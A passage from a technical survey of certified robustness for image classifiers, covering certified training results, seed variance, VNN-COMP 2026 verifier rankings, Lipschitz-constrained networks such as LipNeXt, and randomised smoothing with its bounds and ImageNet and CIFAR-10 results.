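| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP networks | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.89% / 28.35% |

Distillation has helped most with clean accuracy. Its advantage in certified accuracy is less clear, since Kaulen's networks, trained without a teacher, have the highest certified accuracy in two of the three columns. Results also depend on choices such as the teacher. When the AD-CERT team trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points lower than in De Palma's paper. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap.

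At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is only about half a point above that of plain interval training, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this budget. SortNet, whose design limits its sensitivity to any change in the input, certifies 40.39%. Larger images with more labels are even harder to certify. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 labels, CC-Dist certifies about 14% at 1/255.

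Certified networks also still have lower clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack than adversarially trained ones. De Palma's adversarially trained 8/255 teacher has 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% under AutoAttack, while its student has 55.13% and 36.80%. But the student's certified accuracy is within about 1.3 points of its accuracy under attack, whereas the verifier certified none of the 500 images tested on the teacher.

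### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order in which it trains on the images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each at about 99.4% clean accuracy. They tried to certify the same 100 test images on every network. At a budget of 0.007, they certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across networks of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for clean accuracy.

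Le and Cao compared this spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao concluded that the papers' results are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while most of the methods in question train for robustness. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports a mean certified accuracy of 64.43%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points. CC-IBP without distillation reached 63.51% ± 0.25, so CC-Dist's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. At 8/255, the intervals overlap almost entirely. Differences of a few tenths of a point between leading methods, like several in the table above, may be due to chance.

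The budget also explains some of the spread, because it falls in a range where small differences between networks greatly change the share of images certified. The average share fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to differences of only about 0.001 in the budget that a network can withstand.

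A developer could train many networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Each certificate would still be valid, but the network's certified accuracy might be lower on new images. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half almost always did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For networks detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Published figures may be slightly too high for a similar reason. De Palma notes that researchers in this field, De Palma included, tune their settings on the same images they use for evaluation.

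### VNN-COMP 2026

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests how far these methods scale. In July 2026, its organisers ran 13 tools on 3,618 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. Each benchmark counted equally towards the final score, and the best tool on each received 100 points.

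α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in that track. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and it overtook tools that research groups had developed for years. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then CROWN without any splitting, still solved 46% of the tasks.

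The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
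| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Kaulen's certified networks | Not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its tasks were easier because they let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters, yet they were much harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. These transformers were far smaller than those in practical use, with two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Several benchmarks deliberately excluded images that simple methods could settle, so their success rates understate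 how well the tools do on typical images.

A tool's proofs are also reliable only if its code is correct. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark excludes images with known adversarial examples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic are one possible cause of such mistakes.

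Better bounds could reduce the need for splitting. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) reports a bounding method that beat strong branch-and-bound verifiers on some benchmarks without splitting.

For now, verification time limits what can be proved about networks produced by certified training. Ladner and colleagues report that when Kaulen checked six certified networks on 10,000 images each, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks ran for the full 1,000 seconds without an answer, using about 35 days of computing. The time limit can also affect which network looks better. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the narrower of two networks had 66.04% certified accuracy with 6.58% of images undecided, and the wider one had 60.28% with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would have the higher accuracy, at 74.61% against 72.62%.

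## Proving robustness by limiting a network's sensitivity

Bounding a network's outputs requires a new computation for every image. A developer can avoid most of that work by building a network whose scores cannot change quickly anywhere. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Once the developer knows this constant, finding a certified radius for an image takes one subtraction and one division.

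### The margin certificate

Suppose a classifier has two labels and one score f, which is positive for "frog" and negative for "toad". If f has Lipschitz constant K, every change δ to the image satisfies

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖δ‖.

To bring the score to zero, an attacker has to move it by |f(x)|, which requires changing the image by at least |f(x)|/K. Any smaller change therefore leaves the label the same. With a score of 1.2 and K = 2, the certified radius is 0.6.

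With more than two labels, K limits how far the whole list of scores can move, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The attacker closes the gap between the top two scores fastest by lowering one and raising the other equally. If the list moves a distance of K‖δ‖, each of the two scores moves by K‖δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 · K‖δ‖. Hence

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · K).

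Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this formula and trained networks to make the radius larger. Suppose K is 1 and a network scores "frog" 0.9, "toad" 0.4 and every other label lower. The certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. That covers two of the three budgets researchers usually report, 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282), but not 108/255 (0.424).

These are ℓ2 budgets, so they allow much smaller changes than ℓ∞ budgets with similar numbers. With a budget of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each.

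### Local and global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave some of the earliest guarantees for individual images. They used a local constant, which limits how fast the scores can change near one image. If c is the predicted label and L_j(R) is the steepest slope of the margin f_c − f_j within distance R of the image, the prediction cannot change within

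min( R, the smallest value of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) over the other labels j ).

The radius cannot exceed R, because the slope might be steeper beyond R. The developer can try different values of R and keep the one that gives the largest radius.

Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local constants because an ideal classifier is almost flat within each class and changes sharply between classes. A global constant is set by the steepest transition, even for images far from it. In their experiments, local bounds gave radii up to eight times larger than global ones. But they could compute these local bounds only for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks.

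### Why ordinary networks get poor bounds

The simplest bound on a deep network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. For a layer of weighted sums, the ℓ2 constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU, the constant is 1.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, in 2013. The bounds for its eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. With this product as the bound for the whole network, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.000009, about 440 times smaller than one step in one colour value.

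The product is too large because the layers do not all stretch the same change as much as they can. Suppose one layer triples the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product overstated the global constant of a small, ordinary network by a factor of about 40. Using the global constant instead of a local one made the bound worse by only a further factor of 1.13.

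If the network really is that sensitive, even an exact constant would not help much, and a useful certificate requires a less sensitive network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the example of an ordinary 56-layer network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No valid certificate for that image could exceed that distance. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. Soleymani, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the constants of networks with normalisation layers, a standard component, can grow exponentially with depth.

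### Orthogonal layers and norm-preserving activations

Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value reduces the product bound to 1, but it can also make the network far less sensitive than the bound allows. In the two-layer example, the rescaled network would shrink every input to a sixth of its size. The margins and certified radii would shrink too.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so all their singular values are 1. The product bound is therefore exact no matter how many of them a network multiplies together.

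The activation functions between the layers also need to preserve length, but ReLU does not. It turns the vector (3, −4), of length 5, into (3, 0), of length 3. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) showed in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that, under an ℓ2 limit of 1 on every layer, a ReLU network cannot even compute the absolute value of a number x. The obvious construction, which feeds x/√2 and −x/√2 into two ReLUs and adds the results with weights of 1/√2, gives only |x|/2.

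Anil and colleagues proposed sorting activations instead. Their MaxMin function puts the larger of two numbers first, which leaves the length of the vector unchanged. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Multiplying these by weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adding the results gives exactly |x|.

Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is harder. Adding a penalty to the loss for exceeding the limit does not guarantee that the network stays within it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, a November 2026 paper, reports that a network trained with such a penalty exceeded the limit on 95% of sampled pairs of CIFAR-10 images. A penalty ten times larger still left 40% of pairs over the limit and cut clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. The paper therefore describes the networks' robustness as empirical.

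Most certified methods instead train unrestricted numbers and use a formula to convert them into an orthogonal matrix. This guarantees the limit on sensitivity, but the conversion adds computation to every training step, especially for convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights across an image. Few such networks had more than about 100 million parameters, and making them larger brought little improvement.

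### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed both the conversion and the convolutions, which let them train networks with one and two billion parameters. They adjust each orthogonal matrix X directly. An ordinary gradient step would make it slightly non-orthogonal, so they turn the step into a small rotation and multiply:

X ← X · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A.

The exponential of any such A is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training steps are small in large networks, so I + A + A²/2 is often accurate enough. Larger steps need more terms. The approximation errors add up, so after each pass through the training data, Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

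Their replacement for convolutions follows from a theorem. If a convolution on a single channel (one grid of activations) wraps around at the edges, it preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. It can then only shift the grid and perhaps change its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts, which need no weights. Each block of the network works as follows:

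1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
4. Undo the first mixing with Rᵀ and apply a second orthogonal matrix.
5. Add a constant to each channel and take the absolute value of three quarters of them.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so each block's constant is at most 1. The shifts are the only step that moves information between pixels, and removing them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

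The simpler operations also run well in low-precision arithmetic. On the same hardware, one pass through ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter network and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier orthogonal network with 86 million parameters.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each budget.

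| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 budget 36/255 | ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | Not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

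LipNeXt improved most at the larger budget of 1, where its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high. At 36/255, its certified accuracy is only half a point above that of a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. That budget is also very small for a 224 × 224 photograph, which has about 150,000 colour values. The attacker can change fewer than 1% of them by one step each, compared with about 43% at a budget of 1.

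On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt does much better, especially with generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
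| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger budgets, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at a budget of 108/255 by 11.6 points, far more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt did.

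An ℓ2 certificate also covers some ℓ∞ attacks, which allows a rough comparison with the networks certified by bounding their outputs. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.94/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm below 108/255. The largest LipNeXt therefore has at least 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 1.94/255. The best of the ℓ∞ networks reached 66.04% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was 83.54%, compared with LipNeXt's 92.7%.

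LipNeXt still appears to hold the ImageNet record for Lipschitz certificates in late 2026. More recent work has extended the approach to other tasks. *LipSSD* (2026), for example, uses orthogonal layers in a network that locates objects in images. Transformers remain difficult to certify this way because attention, their central operation, multiplies parts of the input by one another and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

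### Certification at run time

The certificate requires only K and the top two scores, which the network already computes to make a prediction. K depends on the weights and not on the image, so the developer can calculate it once and store it. A deployed system could therefore report a certified radius with every prediction with almost no extra computation. By contrast, randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image, usually requires thousands of runs of the network per image, and its certificates are probabilistic.

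However, the stored constant must be a true upper bound. The power method, a common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If each of 32 layers has a constant 1% higher than estimated, the certified radii are about 37% too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) replaces such estimates with bounds proven sound. Rounding while the network runs can also make a certificate false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a method that accounts for this rounding.

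### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 57.0%, almost 20 points below an ordinary network's 76.5%. Some loss is unavoidable if images with different labels lie close together. If an image of a frog and an image of a toad are less than 2r apart, the image halfway between them is within r of both, so no classifier can be correct and robust at radius r on both.

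If every frog is at least 2r from every toad, a suitable function does exist:

f(x) = ½ (distance from x to the nearest toad − distance from x to the nearest frog).

Each distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so f has a constant of at most 1. f is at least r at every known frog and at most −r at every known toad, so all of them have a certified radius of r. But f gives a new image the label of the nearest known image, which is a poor way to classify photographs. The hard part is learning a function with the same limit that also works on new images.

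Orthogonal networks are flexible enough in principle. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves the same for ReLU networks that add each layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many labels need.

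The CIFAR-10 results suggest that much of the lost accuracy comes from too little data and too small a network. The largest LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, size alone has brought slower gains. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 labels at a budget of 1, making LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy. With all 1,000 labels, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 1.3 points of certified accuracy. If each further doubling added as much, it would take about 21 more to reach 50%.

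More data could change that rate. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points at a radius of 36/255, and Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks without generated images. They leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

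## Proving robustness by averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whereas Lipschitz certificates require networks built from special layers, which are much less accurate than ordinary networks on ImageNet. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees with high probability that no small change to the input can alter the result.

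### The smoothed classifier

Call the original network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each number in the input. The developer chooses σ and uses the same value for every input.

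An attacker who changes x shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. The old and new clouds of copies still overlap, and f labels each point in the overlap as it did before. The share of copies with each label can therefore change only by a limited amount, however erratic f is. For Gaussian noise, the overlap depends only on the ℓ2 size of the change relative to σ.

### From differential privacy to a tight bound

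Other researchers had tried similar noise-based methods as heuristic defences before Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, first proved a guarantee. Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database by adding noise to any result computed from it, so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of results. Lecuyer's team treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise provides privacy with parameters a and b, then for every permitted change,

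average score of a label at x ≤ eᵃ · (its average score at the changed image) + b.

Applying this to the top label and its rivals certifies that the prediction cannot change if the top label's average score exceeds the sum of e²ᵃ times the runner-up's and (1 + eᵃ)b.

Lecuyer and colleagues used this to produce the first certificates for ImageNet. They put a small noise-adding network in front of an existing classifier, Inception-v3, and briefly retrained Inception-v3 to work with it. The combined model had 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and its clean accuracy was 69%, down from the original 77.5%.

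Their bound was valid but loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best bound possible from the label probabilities alone. If f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability pA, and every other label with probability at most pB, then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

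Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The formula still holds if pA is replaced by a lower bound and pB by an upper bound. Since pB can be at most 1 − pA, we can substitute that value, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of noisy copies "frog". The certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If f labels 60% of the copies "frog", the radius falls to about 0.13. At 99%, the privacy-based condition certifies a radius of only about 0.28.

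### Why the bound holds

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make an attack easiest. With two labels, it works as follows:

1. Fix a change δ. The smoothed classifier still returns "frog" if f labels more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ "frog".
2. All we know about f is that it labels a share pA of the noisy copies of x "frog". Among all classifiers that do so, find the one that labels the fewest copies of x + δ "frog".
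3. That classifier should say "toad" wherever the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests.
4. In the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve of width σ. For a share pA of the old cloud to lie on the "frog" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x.
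5. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. "Frog" keeps its majority as long as the centre has not reached the boundary, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The bound is tight because any larger change would flip the label for the same worst-case classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f. For a linear classifier, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

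In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same formula using Lipschitz constants. If p(x) is the probability of a label under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network. The gap between two labels' values of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of change in the input, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R. Averaging over noise thus limits the sensitivity of any classifier, while orthogonal layers do this only for networks built from them.

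### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the label A.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

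The algorithm draws new noisy copies in step 2 because a label may be the most common in a small sample partly by luck, and reusing that sample would overstate the label's probability.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "frog", the lower bound on pA is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.145 instead of 1.163, so estimating pA from samples reduces the radius only slightly here.

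It costs more when f is almost always right. Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same label. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and setting that equal to 0.001 gives

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81 × 0.5, or about 1.9, even if f gives the same label to every possible image. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 2.17.

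### What a probabilistic certificate promises

For any image, the algorithm has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed prediction changes. This chance comes from the algorithm's own random noise, so an attacker cannot raise it above 0.1% by choosing a particular image, provided the noise is unpredictable. A service that issued a million certificates could still expect up to 1,000 false ones.

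Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical systems that need absolute guarantees. They also argue that reducing it would take many more samples, but when all samples agree, cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for a given radius. This is because the number needed is proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. If the number of samples is instead kept at 100,000, the same cut lowers the limit in the example from 1.91 to 1.82.

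Certification with the basic method is still slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics processor, so they tested 500 photographs. Certifying all 50,000 in the usual test set would have taken about 64 days. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Its method replaces much of the sampling with calculation, by treating the network as linear near each image and working out how the noise spreads through it.

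A system that needs only a label can use far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds, but their program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions. The theorem guarantees that the true most likely label stays the same within the radius R, but a change slightly smaller than R can shrink that label's lead so much that the program usually abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong label, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, but it doesn't guarantee an answer.

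### Training for noisy images

A large radius requires a base classifier that classifies very noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 photograph has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 194, more than a hundred times the certified radius in the example. Ordinary networks are never trained on such images and often misclassify them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs.

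Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. Their attack looks for a change to the image that maximises

−log(average over the noise of the probability of the correct label).

This is the loss of the smoothed classifier. Cohen's team had tried averaging the logarithms instead, but the resulting attack was ineffective. If the network gives the correct label almost no probability on a few noisy copies, those copies can dominate an average of logarithms, although they barely affect the vote. Salman's team estimated the average from one to eight noisy copies per training image, then trained the network on noisy versions of the resulting adversarial examples.

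Adversarial training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with extra training data. Adversarial training is still a heuristic here, because it only helps to find good weights. The certificates come from the smoothing theorem and would be valid for any weights.

### Denoising before classification

Training a special network for each noise level is expensive. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this requirement makes it impractical to smooth a classifier that someone else has already trained. In 2020 Hadi Salman and others proposed denoised smoothing, which removes the noise before classification:

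f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η)).

The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. A poor denoiser reduces the certified radius but cannot make a certificate false. With the denoisers available in 2020, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a budget of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. As in DiffPure, the model expects image and noise mixed in the proportions √α and √(1 − α). Multiplying a smoothed input x + η by √α gives this mixture if

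σ² = (1 − α)/α,

so the developer can choose the α that matches the required noise level. Unlike DiffPure, the method also counts votes over many noisy copies to bound the probability of each label, which is what makes a certificate possible.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model for a single step instead of the hundreds it uses to generate pictures. The full process adds fresh random noise at every step and tends to produce sharp details that were not in the original. A single step is much faster and gives a blurrier but more faithful image. Certifying one small CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 samples still takes about two minutes at the speed they report.

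Diffusion models also removed noise better than networks trained for one noise level. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 72.3% of the time after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, compared with 60.1% after a model trained only on that noise level.

### Progress on ImageNet

The table gives ImageNet results that Carlini and colleagues collected. The clean accuracy is for the network with the best certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5. DRT, a method from 2021, smooths an ensemble of networks.

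| Method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 2 | Certified at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018 | 33.0% | 16.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67.0% | 49.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 65.0% | 56.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 60.0% | 33.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DRT, 2021 | 52.2% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
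| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Diffusion denoising helped most at small budgets. With very heavy noise, the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of a different object, and at a budget of 3 the method's certified accuracy was about 10 points below DRT's.

Some of the gain came from the classifier, which had 88.6% accuracy on clean photographs without smoothing and was trained on more data than most of the classifiers it was compared with. Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that extra data is not essential. At a budget of 0.5, a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy, and one trained on more data reached 63.0%. After both were briefly retrained on denoised images, they reached 63.8% and 65.5%.

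Smoothing certifies much higher accuracy on ImageNet than deterministic Lipschitz methods do. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reached 54.3% certified accuracy in 2022, while the largest LipNeXt network reached 22.4% in 2026. With that budget, an attacker can change 100 pixels by 25 each on the 0–255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

### Noise, radius and accuracy

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. The table shows this trade-off in the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system at five budgets.

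| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros result from the sampling limit and are not evidence that attacks exist. With 10,000 samples per image and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three noise levels. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit at σ = 0.25 only to 0.95, so the developer has to increase σ to certify a budget of 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by almost 23 points.

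A single system has to use one noise level, so it cannot combine the best figures from different rows. A developer who wants some certificates at a budget of 2 has to accept 50.0% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5, instead of 71.1%.

### The dimension limit for ℓ∞ changes

The smoothing theorem covers ℓ2 changes, but many threat models use the ℓ∞ norm. As with LipNeXt, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R also gives an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d, where d is the number of values in the input.

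This conversion works well for small images and small budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 0.435. At that budget, Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% certified accuracy and 86.2% clean accuracy with the best of many models, some of which had trained on extra data. Both figures are two to three points higher than those of the best deterministic ℓ∞ network from VNN-COMP 2026. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and their best certified accuracy at 1.75 was 25%, compared with about 35% for interval training.

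The loss is severe for larger images. A 224 × 224 photograph has d = 150,528, so the radius of 1.16 from the worked example becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.003, less than one colour step. Certifying the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is larger than the range from black to white.

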